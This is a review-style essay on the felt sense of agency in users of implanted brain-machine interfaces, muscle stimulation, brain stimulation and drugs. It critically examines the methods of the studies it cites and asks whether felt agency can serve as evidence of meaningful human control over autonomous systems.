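Scalp electrodes record a blurred mixture of activity from large areas of the brain, and the decoder that drove the robotic hand could barely distinguish imagined movement from rest. Electrodes inside the motor cortex record the firing of nearby neurons. Bertoni and colleagues report that such recordings from one man with a spinal cord injury were enough to distinguish four movements of the same hand, each with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

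An implant also lets experimenters separate a command from the movement that normally follows it. When a healthy person decides to close a hand, they see and feel it close. This man's injury stops most commands from reaching his hand. Instead, a computer reads them from his motor cortex and stimulates his forearm muscles through a sleeve of 130 electrodes. The computer can therefore make his real hand make the movement he commands, do the opposite or stay still, and it can also move the hand when he has commanded nothing.

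### A hand that obeys or does the opposite

In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) tested whether a man using an implanted brain-machine interface felt he had generated each movement. He had injured his neck in a diving accident and was 22 when he joined the trial. Surgeons implanted 96 electrodes in his brain in 2014, and he had used the system for more than 800 hours by the time of the experiments.

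On each trial, a voice told him to open or close his hand, or to straighten or bend his thumb. Every 100 milliseconds, the decoder gave each movement a score between −1 and 1 and selected the one with the highest score above zero. On a random half of the trials, the computer produced the opposite movement. A screen hid his arm and showed a life-sized virtual hand in its place. In the first experiment, only the virtual hand moved, while the sleeve delivered a current that he could feel but that did not move his hand. In the second, only his real hand moved. In the third, both moved, and the computer could reverse the movement of each hand independently.

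After each trial, he answered yes or no to "Are you the one who generated the movement?" and rated his confidence from 0 to 100. His answers measure felt agency. The reversals changed his actual control, because on those trials the hand did something he had not chosen.

With the virtual hand alone, he said yes on 93.8 per cent of matched trials and 5.2 per cent of reversed ones. With his real hand alone, the figures were 97.5 and 8.8 per cent. These are the results when both moved:

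| Virtual hand | Real hand | Answered "yes" | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As commanded | As commanded | 100% | 84 |
| Opposite | As commanded | 68.9% | 59 |
| As commanded | Opposite | 52.2% | 55 |
| Opposite | Opposite | 7.6% | 72 |

When both hands did the opposite of what the patient intended, he had still triggered the movement, because nothing happened until the decoder recognised his command. He denied generating it more than 90% of the time. He evidently judged whether the movement was the one he had chosen, which is closer to judging control than causal responsibility.

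The middle rows show that the real hand influenced the implanted man more than the virtual hand did. In contrast, vision dominated for the scalp BCI users tested by Evans and colleagues, whose own hands never moved. The implanted man still claimed the movement about half the time when his own hand did the opposite of what he had commanded but the virtual hand obeyed. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, since the question doesn't specify which hand's movement it means.

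It is also unclear what he felt. He could not judge the position of his finger joints better than chance, yet outside the experiment he could identify movements produced by the sleeve without looking. Serino and colleagues suggest that he may have learned which pattern of stimulation on his skin went with which movement.

The near-perfect scores in the matched conditions don't reflect everyday use of the device. Serino and colleagues kept only trials in which the participant held the correct command above the threshold for at least 600 milliseconds, and they dropped a session of 128 trials in which he reported trouble controlling the device and no sense of agency. They analysed 60 per cent of all trials. This selection makes sense for a study of mismatched feedback, but it excludes the trials in which his control was worst.

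### What the motor cortex recorded

From about 270 milliseconds after the decoder detected the command, signals in the motor cortex differed between trials with and without felt agency. This doesn't show that the cortex encodes a feeling of agency, because the hand had also moved as commanded in most trials with felt agency, and the same signals differed between matched and reversed feedback.

Serino and colleagues therefore combined his answers and confidence ratings into one score and statistically removed the effects of feedback and type of movement. The slow voltage changes recorded by the electrodes, called local field potentials, still predicted what remained of the score, but they explained at most 3 per cent of its variance. The neurons' firing rates didn't predict it significantly. The motor cortex seems to carry some information about the feeling of agency beyond what the feedback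 explains, but far too little to infer that feeling from a single trial.

Felt agency was also related to how well the decoder worked. Serino and colleagues measured the decoder's performance by adding up its above-threshold output for the correct movement over four seconds. The total was much higher when the real hand made that movement than when it made the opposite one (*d* = 1.24), whereas the virtual hand's movement made no significant difference. After the real hand moved, activity in the motor cortex came to reflect the movement the hand had made more than the one the man had intended. If he tried to open his hand and the sleeve closed it, the decoder's output for opening soon weakened.

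This could help engineers, because a movement the user can feel may keep the decoder accurate. Serino and colleagues go further and propose that the sense of agency itself affects decoding. To test this, they compared "yes" and "no" trials with identical feedback. The decoder did better on "yes" trials in both mixed conditions, but the difference was significant in only one. A strong, steady command could also have produced both the better decoding and the "yes", without any effect from the sense of agency.

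### When he intended to move and when his hand moved

The same man later took part in a clock experiment by Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*. He held a ball and squeezed it whenever he felt the urge, and a tone sounded 300 milliseconds later. He used the usual rotating clock to report one time per trial, either when he had intended to squeeze, when his hand had moved or when the tone had sounded. In some blocks, the experimenters had the sleeve close his hand without any command. In others, they kept the sleeve inactive when the decoder detected a command.

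His judgements were about half a second early overall. The table gives them in milliseconds relative to the moment when the hand moved, or would have moved if the sleeve had been on:

| Trials | Judged time of intention | Judged time of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Intention, movement and tone | −597 | −526 |
| Sleeve moves the hand without a command | – | −355 |
| Command, but the hand doesn't move | −796 | – |

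When the participant intended to move and his hand moved, the two events seemed to him 71 milliseconds apart. The gap was 441 milliseconds when calculated from his judgements in separate blocks, where each event occurred without the other. Noel and colleagues call this compression a new form of intentional binding, between an intention and an action rather than between an action and its effect.

Part of the compression may have occurred simply because the man with the implant was late to notice a movement he hadn't expected, as people were with the forced twitch in Haggard and colleagues' clock experiment. Bertoni and colleagues argue that surprise can't explain the result because his judgements of the tone didn't shift, but someone can notice an unexpected movement late and still time the tone after it normally.

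The perceived interval between movement and tone doesn't fit the usual reading of binding, that a shorter interval means more agency. With the full sequence, he judged the interval to be 314 milliseconds, slightly longer than it really was. When the sleeve moved his hand without a command, the movement seemed 171 milliseconds later and the tone's judged time didn't change significantly, which implies a perceived interval of roughly 140 milliseconds. By the usual reading, he would have had more agency over the movement when a machine imposed it. However, Noel and colleagues report a partial replication of ordinary binding in a supplementary analysis.

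They also compared the clock reports with the neural recordings. On average, firing in the motor cortex began to rise within about 14 milliseconds of the moment he said he had intended to move, though they put the uncertainty at around 120 milliseconds. In 8 of 66 neurons, the number of spikes before the movement correlated with the reported time of intention. At the threshold they used, about three neurons would be expected to show such a correlation by chance.

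On trials where the decoder output driving the hand was strongest, the participant judged his intention to be later and his movement earlier, so the two seemed closer together. Noel and colleagues didn't collect agency ratings, so they couldn't check whether he felt more in control on those trials.

### A rhythm before the movement

Bertoni and colleagues used data from both experiments to examine the half-second before the hand moved. They began with the trials on which the virtual and real hands did not match, because his answers varied most there. They found that the phase of a brain rhythm at about 8 cycles per second, meaning the point it had reached in its cycle, predicted whether he would say yes. About 250 milliseconds before the movement, the rhythm tended to be near one point in its cycle on "yes" trials and near the opposite point on "no" trials. Neither the strength of the rhythm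 nor the neurons' average firing rate made a significant difference.

The difference comes before the feedback, so the feedback can't explain it. Bertoni and colleagues suggest that the rhythm affects how well motor areas send predictions to the areas that process the result, as the comparator model would require.

Bertoni and colleagues then analysed 61 trials from the clock experiment and found a similar phase before movements that the patient judged as early. They counted these as high-agency trials because he had judged voluntary movements as earlier than those imposed by the sleeve. When the sleeve moved his hand without a command, the phase was not related to his judgements in this way. They acknowledge that other studies still need to validate this time shift as a marker of agency.

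To test the finding in other people, the researchers asked 30 healthy volunteers to imagine squeezing their right hand while wearing scalp electrodes. A virtual hand then closed, and the volunteers rated from 1 to 9 how much they felt they had generated the movement. The phase of their alpha rhythm before the movement differed between high and low ratings. The difference was clearest in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, and also appeared in the motor cortex.

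The volunteers controlled the virtual hand on only a third of the trials. On the rest, a program closed it after a random delay of about four seconds, and Bertoni and colleagues analysed only these sham trials. None of the volunteers realised that some trials were sham. Average ratings were 5.75 for sham trials and 5.57 for real ones, but they were similar partly because the instructions told volunteers to use the whole scale and treat 5 as its midpoint.

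The rhythm therefore predicted differences in felt agency among people who had no control over the movement they were rating. Engineers might learn something about an operator's experience by monitoring this rhythm, but a favourable phase would not show that the operator's command had reached the machine.

In a further experiment, ten volunteers lifted a finger while a virtual finger moved slightly before or after their own. The same kind of phase difference appeared, but the volunteers were judging whether the two movements matched. Bertoni and colleagues also decline to conclude that the patient and the volunteers share one mechanism, because the frequencies and tasks differed. The strongest effect in the volunteers came from an area where the patient had no electrodes.

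### What users say when the device errs

In the reversal experiments, the computer introduced errors by design, after the decoder had read the command correctly. In ordinary use, both the user and the engineer may be unable to tell what caused an error. For *What is it like to use a BCI?*, Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020) interviewed nine people with physical impairments who had used BCIs in medical research. Two had implants that controlled a robotic arm, six had used scalp electrodes successfully, and one had tried an optical device without success.

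Those who could operate a device generally felt like the author of what it did. Walter, who used scalp electrodes, estimated that his commands worked about 95 per cent of the time and said of the rest, "still, it was me who was active". Nicole, who had an implant, said the robotic arm became her arm on about the second day of training. (The names are pseudonyms.)

Their accounts of errors varied more. Walter got cross with himself for not concentrating. Wolfgang, who also used a scalp interface, felt responsible because the computer "just can't help it", but he also blamed noise from a building site and wondered whether the measurements had been poor. Karl accepted responsibility for what he had done voluntarily, but mostly not for system errors. Both implant users attributed errors to the technology. Neil complained that computers are sometimes "dumb at figuring out what your brains are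 thinking". Nicole said the technical team usually had to find a fault in the training, hardware or software, because "my brain was doing what it was supposed to do".

Later writers have drawn opposite conclusions from such interviews. *Consent in flux* (2026) cites Walter's annoyance as evidence that users blame themselves and have come to include the device in their sense of who is acting. An editorial, *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2022), says that users tend to deny responsibility for unsuccessful or harmful actions, and contrasts this with a German survey that found strong support for holding BCI users responsible. The interviews contain examples of both attitudes, sometimes from the same person, and nine people are too few to establish which is more common.

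Kögel and colleagues suggest that accepting credit for successes while rejecting blame for failures may reflect an illusion of control. That would fit the experiments in which success raised ratings of agency. But a user whose decoder misread a correct command is right to reject the result. In the laboratory, Serino and colleagues could check the man's "no" against the command they had decoded. Nobody could check Nicole's account this way, and she may have been repeating what the engineers told her.

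The implant users' comments resemble the laboratory answers more than the scalp users' comments do. This may be because errors are easier to recognise when the decoder is more reliable. When the signal is weak, users can always suspect that they failed to concentrate, as van Acken's students did when a prerecorded hand made the wrong gesture. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025), all seven users of a scalp device reported only partial or low control, and some gave the computer part of the credit. The interviews also asked about responsibility over weeks or years of use, whereas the man in the laboratory answered about a movement he had made seconds earlier.

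### What one or two patients can establish

Serino, Noel and Bertoni and their colleagues all studied the same man, so their implant results don't independently confirm one another. One patient can still reveal a mechanism. Because the computer reversed his commands at random, Serino and colleagues can be confident that the reversals changed his answers. They also showed that felt and seen movement can have opposing effects on a person's sense of agency, which is nearly impossible to test in someone with an intact spinal cord.

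A single patient can't show how common a response is. If only 5 per cent of implant users would react as he did, a researcher picking one at random would have a 5 per cent chance of finding such a person, so one positive case rules out only shares below 5 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Two positive cases out of two would rule out shares below about 22 per cent, because 0.22² ≈ 0.05. This patient was also not chosen at random. He had volunteered for brain surgery, practised for hundreds of hours, and scored between the 92nd and 99th percentiles on tests of verbal ability, attention and working memory.

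This man's percentages also cannot serve as norms. Serino and colleagues give margins of less than one percentage point for the two mixed conditions, but with roughly a hundred trials in each, the ordinary margin of error would be nine or ten points either way. Even that wider margin describes only how he would answer in further trials of the same kind.

A trained, healthy operator might respond differently. The patient was used to waiting an average of 1.2 seconds between the signal to start and the decoder's response, a delay that a pilot might experience as a loss of control. Years of paralysis and practice may also have changed how his brain represents movement and judges its timing. The cue that influenced him most was the movement of his own hand. An operator steering a drone with an implant would have no such cue unless engineers added one, and would have to judge from the display.

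The results from healthy volunteers extend only the finding about the rhythm before movement. Bertoni and colleagues didn't repeat the clock experiment with them, because a machine would have had to move the volunteers' real arms, which they considered hardly feasible. The evidence that the perceived time between intention and action is compressed therefore still comes only from one man's reports.

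## Muscle stimulation, brain stimulation and drugs

Electrical muscle stimulation sends a current through the skin to make a muscle contract. In the paralysed man's arm, it carried out commands that his injury had blocked. In a healthy arm, it can move a finger slightly before the person would have moved it, which speeds up reactions. The person intends the movement and feels their own body make it, but a machine determines when it happens. Brain stimulation and drugs pose a different difficulty because they can alter how the brain produces the feeling of agency or judges time.

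### A finger that moves early

In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) asked twelve people to tap a target on a touchscreen as soon as it appeared. Electrodes on the forearm delivered a single pulse that bent the ring finger so that it tapped the screen. The pulse came at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling from the pulse. After each of 50 taps, participants rated their sense of agency from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

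Without stimulation, participants took 267 milliseconds on average to tap. When the pulse came just as the target appeared, the tap followed within about 48 milliseconds and the average rating was 1.25. When the pulse came about 300 milliseconds after the target, the rating rose to 6.81, but the tap was no faster than without stimulation. For pulses up to 250 milliseconds after the target, delaying the pulse by 100 milliseconds delayed the tap by 99, so the stimulator determined the timing of the tap.

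Kasahara and colleagues defined the time gained as a person's usual reaction time minus their reaction time with the pulse. They then fitted a curve to everyone's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

felt agency = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (time gained − 77.6)))

Converted back to the seven-point scale, the curve gives these values:

| Time gained (ms) | Rating predicted by the curve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 |
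| 40 | 4.9 |
| 80 | 3.9 |
| 160 | 2.2 |

They recommend a gain of 80 milliseconds. If a typical reaction takes 280 milliseconds and the muscle takes 40 milliseconds to respond, the pulse should come 280 − 80 − 40 = 160 milliseconds after the target. The paper's title says that this speeds people up "Without Compromising Agency", but the curve has fallen roughly halfway at 80 milliseconds. The fitted curves also differ between participants, predicting a rating of about 6.0 at this gain for one and 4.7 for another.

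A second experiment tested the 160-millisecond pulse on twelve new people. They rated their agency higher than with a pulse delivered when the target appeared, but lower than when they tapped by themselves and felt only a tingle. When they relaxed and let the pulse move the finger, the average rating was 1.1, so the feeling of agency required an intention to tap. This group's usual reaction time was only 229 milliseconds. Assuming a 40-millisecond muscle delay, the pulse would have sped up their taps by about 30 milliseconds, so the experiment probably didn't test the recommended gain of 80.

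People can evidently feel that they made a movement the machine triggered. In the first experiment, the average rating was 5.13 for taps that came up to 80 milliseconds early. One participant said that when he answered 7, he hadn't noticed the stimulation moving him. His answer was partly right, because he wanted to tap and may already have started to. But the stimulation also moved the finger when people relaxed, so a participant who had decided at the last moment not to tap would have tapped anyway. The task never called for holding back, so nobody had a reason to find this out.

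### When the machine and the person disagree

Tajima and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Touch is This?*, showed fifteen people colour words in coloured letters, such as "red" in blue. Participants tapped with the left or right hand to name either the word or the colour. The stimulator moved either the hand for the correct answer or the hand for the wrong one, at one of seven times between 100 and 600 milliseconds after the word appeared.

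When both hands tapped, agency ratings were high if the person's own tap came first and low if the machine's did. When only one hand tapped, ratings also depended on the outcome, with participants feeling more agency over correct answers than wrong ones at the same stimulation timing. Tajima and colleagues interpret this as people taking credit for success, as they do in tasks without stimulation.

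The lower ratings may have another cause. The researchers assumed that the person and the machine agreed whenever taps came from only one side. But someone who meant to use the other hand could have stopped after feeling the machine tap. Such trials would have been counted as agreement, and they would be more common among wrong answers because people usually meant to answer correctly. Some low ratings may therefore have been accurate reports that the tap wasn't what the person wanted.

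Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, measured actual control alongside the ratings. Their device stimulates a muscle only after detecting electrical activity that shows the muscle has started to respond to the brain. The device can still save time because a muscle takes tens of milliseconds to build up force, and stimulation speeds this up. In a simple reaction task, twelve people tapped after 175 milliseconds with the device and 199 without it.

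Participants then had to tap for a green light and hold still for a red one. In a comparison condition, a pulse came at a fixed time, about 179 milliseconds after either light.

| Condition | Correct responses | Felt agency, green light | Felt agency, red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation triggered by the user's muscle | 89.2% | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Stimulation at a fixed time | 50.4% | 3.5 | 1.5 |

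Half the lights were red, so a machine that always tapped would score 50 per cent. With fixed timing, participants' decisions made almost no difference to whether they tapped, and they knew it. One said they had "tried not to move". Felt agency fell along with actual control here, because the red lights made the loss of control obvious.

The green-light ratings are more surprising. Fixed stimulation did what people wanted on those trials and made them only about 26 milliseconds faster than they had been in practice. The curve from *Preemptive Action* predicts a rating of about 5.2 for that gain, but the average was 3.5. The question was different, since Tanaka and colleagues asked how much people felt in control of their action rather than whether they had done it. Perhaps the red lights had also taught participants that the machine would move them whatever they decided. If that explains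 the low ratings, an operator who has never needed to hold back will tend to overrate their control.

### Stimulation timed to the readiness potential

An experimenter can roughly predict when someone will move in response to a red or green light. There is no such cue when people move whenever they like, but a slow shift in voltage over the brain's motor areas, called the readiness potential, begins up to two seconds before a voluntary movement. Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann (2024), in *Sense of Agency in Closed-loop Muscle Stimulation*, used it to trigger the stimulator.

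Participants tapped a screen 75 times at moments of their choosing. A classifier learned to distinguish the second before each movement from a second of rest, using the slope of the voltage at selected electrodes. In the next block, participants relaxed while the stimulator moved the finger at times drawn from their earlier behaviour. In the last block, they again tapped when they felt the urge. The classifier checked their brain activity ten times a second and switched on the stimulator when it detected an intention to move. A tone sounded 200, 350 or 500 milliseconds after each tap, and participants estimated the delay. They also rated their control at the end of each block. The analysis covered ten people.

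| Block | Average error in judging the delay (ms) | Felt control |
|---|---|---|
| Free tapping | −161 | Highest |
| Stimulation without intention | −135 | Lowest |
| Stimulation triggered by brain signals | −162 | In between |

The ratings differed significantly between all three blocks, but no two blocks differed significantly in their interval estimates. Gehrke and colleagues call the similar estimates a hint that the system maintained the sense of agency. But people underestimated the delay about as much when the stimulator moved them without their intending to move, so the estimates can't support that reading. The researchers acknowledge that binding may come from a perceived causal link rather than from agency. Ten people are also too few to rule out a real difference of 25 milliseconds.

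The control ratings are also hard to interpret because the system often got the timing wrong. The researchers set the classifier to accept false alarms on 15 per cent of resting segments. Participants waited two or three seconds before tapping. Even with only one independent check a second, the chance of a false alarm within three seconds would be 1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39 per cent. Several participants thought the stimulation was random. Two remembered it coinciding with their intention only three or four times, and another estimated an overlap of 40 per cent. When the classifier missed an intention, participants tapped by themselves, so the higher rating in the last block may reflect those ordinary taps.

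How much actual control the system gave people is unknown, because the researchers had no independent record of when participants intended to move. They looked for one in a brain wave that occurs about 200 milliseconds after a movement begins. The wave was largest when the stimulator moved people who hadn't intended to move. But among movements that the stimulator caused, it didn't differ significantly between the last two blocks, so the researchers couldn't use it to distinguish well-timed pulses from unwanted ones.

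### How the stimulator affects the clock method

Kasahara and colleagues avoided measuring intentional binding because, in their task, the person might push the screen after the machine's tap, and there would be no way to know which of the two the tone was bound to. Nagai and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding and explicit sense of agency*, tried to solve this problem by asking people to judge whichever press came first.

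Their first experiment used the rotating clock with 48 people. Participants pressed a switch themselves, had the stimulator move their finger to press it, or felt a tingle that caused no movement. A tone followed 250 milliseconds later. The shifts below are calculated from the judgement errors, because the paper's own list of shifts appears to swap the last two conditions.

| Event before the tone | Shift of the event (ms) | Shift of the tone (ms) | Perceived interval (ms) |
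|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary press | +36 | −85 | 129 |
| Press by the stimulator | +15 | −72 | 163 |
| Tingle without movement | +13 | −57 | 180 |

Participants judged all three intervals to be much shorter than 250 milliseconds, including the one that began with a tingle, when they hadn't intended, caused or moved anything. Nagai and colleagues suggest that the unusual sensation may have helped people predict the tone, or that noise in the room made the tone's timing less certain. Because the tingle from the stimulator may itself shorten the judged interval, a study that added stimulation to only one condition could mistake the tingle's effect for a change in agency.

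Nagai and colleagues relied on the shift of the press instead, which was statistically significant only when people pressed voluntarily. In a second experiment, seventeen people released the switch and pressed it again, with stimulation starting between 0 and 100 milliseconds after the release. Only stimulation at 20 milliseconds produced a significant shift, and they chose this as the timing that preserves agency.

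The choice of 20 milliseconds depends more on how consistent people were than on how much binding they showed. The average shift was 23 milliseconds with stimulation at 20 milliseconds, but 31 with stimulation at 60. The larger shift was not significant because it varied twice as much between people. The smaller one has a *p*-value of roughly 0.015, estimated from its mean and spread, and would not be significant after correction for the eight conditions tested. The ratings don't support choosing 20 milliseconds either. The median rating at that timing was 4 out of 7, and ratings were significantly lower than when participants pressed by themselves with a tingle.

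Ten men then used the chosen timing in a reaction task. They pressed faster than with a tingle alone, and their agency ratings weren't significantly lower. With so few people, this is weak evidence that the feeling of agency was unaffected. The men also had more actual control than Kasahara's participants, because nothing happened until they released the switch themselves.

### Stimulating the brain

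Brain stimulation can change binding without changing the task. In *Disrupting the experience of control in the human brain*, Moore, Ruge and colleagues (2010) used theta-burst stimulation, a series of rapid magnetic pulses that temporarily disrupts a small area of cortex. Participants pressed a key and then felt a mild electrical stimulus on the skin. Disrupting the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare voluntary actions, weakened the binding between the key press and the stimulus. Stimulation of the sensorimotor cortex, which handles the execution and feel of a movement, had no significant effect.

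The key worked the same way throughout, so participants' actual control over the stimulus didn't change. If binding reflects felt agency, they felt less agency even though they had the same control. If binding reflects the perception of time or causation, the magnetic pulses may have altered that perception instead.

Later findings on the same area are inconsistent. *Predicting the Sensory Consequences of Self-Generated Actions* describes an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the area extended the range of delays over which binding occurred, but only when delivered before the action. *The Agent Brain*, a 2017 review, describes a study by Cavazzana and colleagues that used weak direct current through electrodes on the scalp. Anodal current is thought to make the cortex more excitable and cathodal current less so, yet both reduced binding. This makes it hard to argue that agency simply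 rises or falls with activity in the area.

The review also reports that anodal current over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, strengthened binding only when people chose their actions freely. This is some evidence that intention contributes to binding. The current was the same whether or not people had a choice, so a general effect on time perception should have appeared in both cases.

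Khalighinejad and Haggard (2015) stimulated the angular gyrus, a region of the parietal lobe that brain-imaging studies had linked to judgements of agency. Anodal current over the left angular gyrus weakened binding, and cathodal current there had no effect. Current over the cerebellum, which helps to predict the results of movements, seems to affect binding less. *Neurostimulation and Sense of Agency* (Bonuomo, Perrotta and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with the clock method in which the current did not significantly change binding, whether applied before or during the task.

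These researchers all wanted to learn how the brain produces the sense of agency, but an engineer might use brain stimulation to make an operator faster. Tanaka and colleagues describe a technique called Primed Action, in which a magnetic pulse too weak to move the hand prepares the motor system to respond. The person still makes the movement, so they can in principle decide against it. The technique speeds up responses by only 8 milliseconds, and nobody has validated it in tasks that involve a decision. Anyone testing it with binding would also need to know how the pulse affects time judgements when the person isn't acting.

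### Drugs, hormones and lost sleep

Drugs affect the whole brain, so they could change a binding score in even more ways. James Moore and collaborators have reported stronger binding in people with Parkinson's disease after dopaminergic medication (2010), in healthy volunteers given a low dose of ketamine (2011) and in women given testosterone (2017). None of these substances changed what a keypress did. The ketamine result is especially hard to reconcile with the view that stronger binding means more agency, because ketamine can make people feel detached from their own bodies.

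To see how a drug could mislead, suppose it makes every interval seem 15 per cent shorter:

| Average estimate (ms) | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Interval after the person's own keypress | 300 | 255 |
| Same interval between two tones | 340 | 289 |
| Binding (the difference) | 40 | 34 |

A drug study needs a baseline taken under the drug, because the two-tone trials show that interval estimates also shrank when there was no action. A researcher who measured only keypresses would see estimates fall by 45 milliseconds and conclude that the drug had strengthened the sense of agency. Comparing the keypress estimate of 255 milliseconds under the drug with the same person's sober baseline of 340 would make binding appear to more than double, from 40 milliseconds to 85.

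Even with the correct subtraction, binding in the example falls from 40 to 34 milliseconds, although the drug only shrank all intervals in proportion. As a share of the baseline, binding is 11.8 per cent in both conditions. If the drug instead took a fixed 45 milliseconds off every estimate, the difference in milliseconds would stay the same and the percentage would rise. Researchers would have to test several delays to find out which kind of change the drug produces before choosing between the two scores.

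Medication for Parkinson's disease also changes movement. A patient who is stiff or slow without the drug may press the key more gradually and be less sure when the press happened. Gutzeit and colleagues favour an account in which the perceived time of an event with uncertain timing shifts towards that of an event with more certain timing. If the drug makes the keypress less gradual, binding could change because patients can better judge when they pressed the key, not because they feel more responsible for the tone. Two tones would be a poor baseline here because they involve no movement. The comparison should also include keypresses that cause nothing and passive finger movements, both with and without the medication.

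Alcohol, a night without sleep, and stimulants such as modafinil, methylphenidate and amphetamine all affect alertness. Drowsy people tend to estimate delays less precisely, and imprecise estimates drift towards the middle of the range. A tired pilot might therefore overestimate a 200-millisecond delay and underestimate one of 800 milliseconds. Because shorter estimates are taken to indicate a stronger sense of agency, an experiment with mostly long delays would seem to show that sleep loss increased the pilot's sense of agency and that a stimulant which restored accuracy reduced it.

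Alertness also affects actual control, because a sleepy operator may notice too late that a command needs cancelling. The red- and green-light task from the muscle-stimulation study would test this more directly, since it measures how often people succeed in holding back. Time estimates could accompany that test, but the researcher would need to alternate baseline and keypress trials, because the amount of a drug in the blood changes over a session and a baseline from the first half-hour may no longer apply in the second.

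## Whether felt agency can serve as a test of human control

Most researchers have measured felt agency to learn about the feeling itself. In his master's thesis at Radboud University, *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), Tiebosch proposes using felt agency to evaluate control. He argues that experiments on the sense of agency support a well-known philosophical account of meaningful human control, and that intentional binding and similar measures could therefore help to show whether people have such control over an autonomous system. The argument goes back to his bachelor's thesis, *Meaningful Human Control and the Sense of Agency* (2021). It doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal, but it spells out a step that many writers on automation take without argument.

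Tiebosch follows philosophers who hold that people can control a machine they aren't steering if it does what they have reason to want. On this view, a more autonomous machine doesn't always leave people with less control, as it would if control meant steering. A log of keypresses can't show this kind of control, but people seem to feel agency over a machine that serves their goals, even when it doesn't carry out some of their commands. If the feeling reliably followed this kind of alignment, engineers could measure it in a simulator as evidence of control.

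### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A person on a potent drug may act without responding to reasons, while a brainwashed person may respond to reasons that are not their own. The paper treats an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and derives two conditions for meaningful human control.

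Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. This includes how it would respond in other circumstances. For example, if there were children at the target, a weapon system that met this condition would detect them, and it would hold fire if their presence gave the commander a reason to call off the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It gave good answers, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

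Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Both conditions can be met without the operator. The system may track the reasons of legislators or designers, and the person who can answer for it may be a commander. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who, to gain an advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war has meaningful control over it and deserves the blame.

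Tiebosch relies on a later refinement by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who order reasons by their distance from the action. Wanting to lock a door is a proximal reason, and wanting to avoid a burglary is a more distal one. They suggest a possible design rule, under which a system should respond to a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. The dot-steering experiment seems to fit this rule closely. The computer ignored keypresses that would have turned the dot away from the square, and at long lags the students felt more in control.

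### Which condition a feeling could bear on

Whether a system tracks people's reasons depends on how it would behave if those reasons changed, and the dot experiment never changed them. The computer's goal happened to match the students', so high agency ratings can't show that the system would have responded to a different goal.

The reasons an automated system should track may also differ from its operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect an automated car to obey traffic law, but not necessarily to follow the driver's own interpretation of it. A driver in a hurry could therefore feel thwarted by a car that tracks the reasons it should.

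Tiebosch answers contrary findings by arguing that the machine in those experiments wasn't aligned with the operator. He says the automation in the ONERA flight simulator took decisions away from people, and recommendations they could reject or modify might have preserved their sense of agency. But the cadets at the radar screen could reject every recommendation, and they still felt less responsible. Operators of a remote construction machine felt less agency with goal-directed assistance, and he suggests that the goal as they understood it differed from the one the machine was pursuing.

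That may be true, but he gives no independent measure of alignment for either experiment. If a loss of felt agency is itself the evidence of misalignment, no result could count against the proposal. The ONERA software also chose headings that would avoid a collision, which is what the operators wanted. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) similarly reports that greater robot autonomy improved people's performance but reduced their sense of agency.

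Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than Tiebosch suggests. He takes the emergency-braking study to show that drivers keep their sense of agency if they understand and anticipate the system, but the drivers in that study didn't know the system existed. The dot, joystick and braking experiments all collected ratings, but he names binding as the tool for evaluating control.

Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London argues on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog (ICRC, 2018) that digital technology can limit human agency and shape how people think about the use of force. If so, an operator and a weapon system could agree because the system has changed what the operator considers reasonable. The operators whom the system had influenced most would then score highest on a measure of alignment.

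Felt agency is more plausibly relevant to tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system may escape meaningful control if commanders "do not perceive the ownership of these actions". They also call for psychological research into whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part. Tiebosch adds that people with a strong sense of agency tend to take responsibility for what the system does, while those with a weak one tend to disown it.

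But tracing also requires understanding, which a feeling of agency can't provide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets the tracing condition, yet the commanders might score well on a test of felt agency. A weak feeling of agency could therefore be a useful warning, but a strong one would be little evidence that the condition is met. And since the condition concerns what people understand about their responsibility, asking them would be simpler than inferring it from their judgments of time.

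### When people choose the outcome and when chance does

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, come close to testing the proposal directly. In their simple online game, a ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points. In one condition, participants pressed an arrow key, the computer spoke that direction aloud, and the ghost moved that way. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random. Participants triggered the movement in both conditions but controlled its direction only with the arrow keys, which they used to choose the winning side 99 per cent of the time.

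The 47 people in the analysis estimated the interval either from their keypress to the voice or from the voice to the ghost's movement. After correction for interval length, they judged the interval to the voice 42 milliseconds too short on average and the interval to the movement 31 milliseconds too long. Choosing the direction themselves made no significant difference to these estimates. But when asked how far they had caused the ghost to move, they mostly said they had caused the movement after using the arrow keys and mostly said they had not after pressing the space bar.

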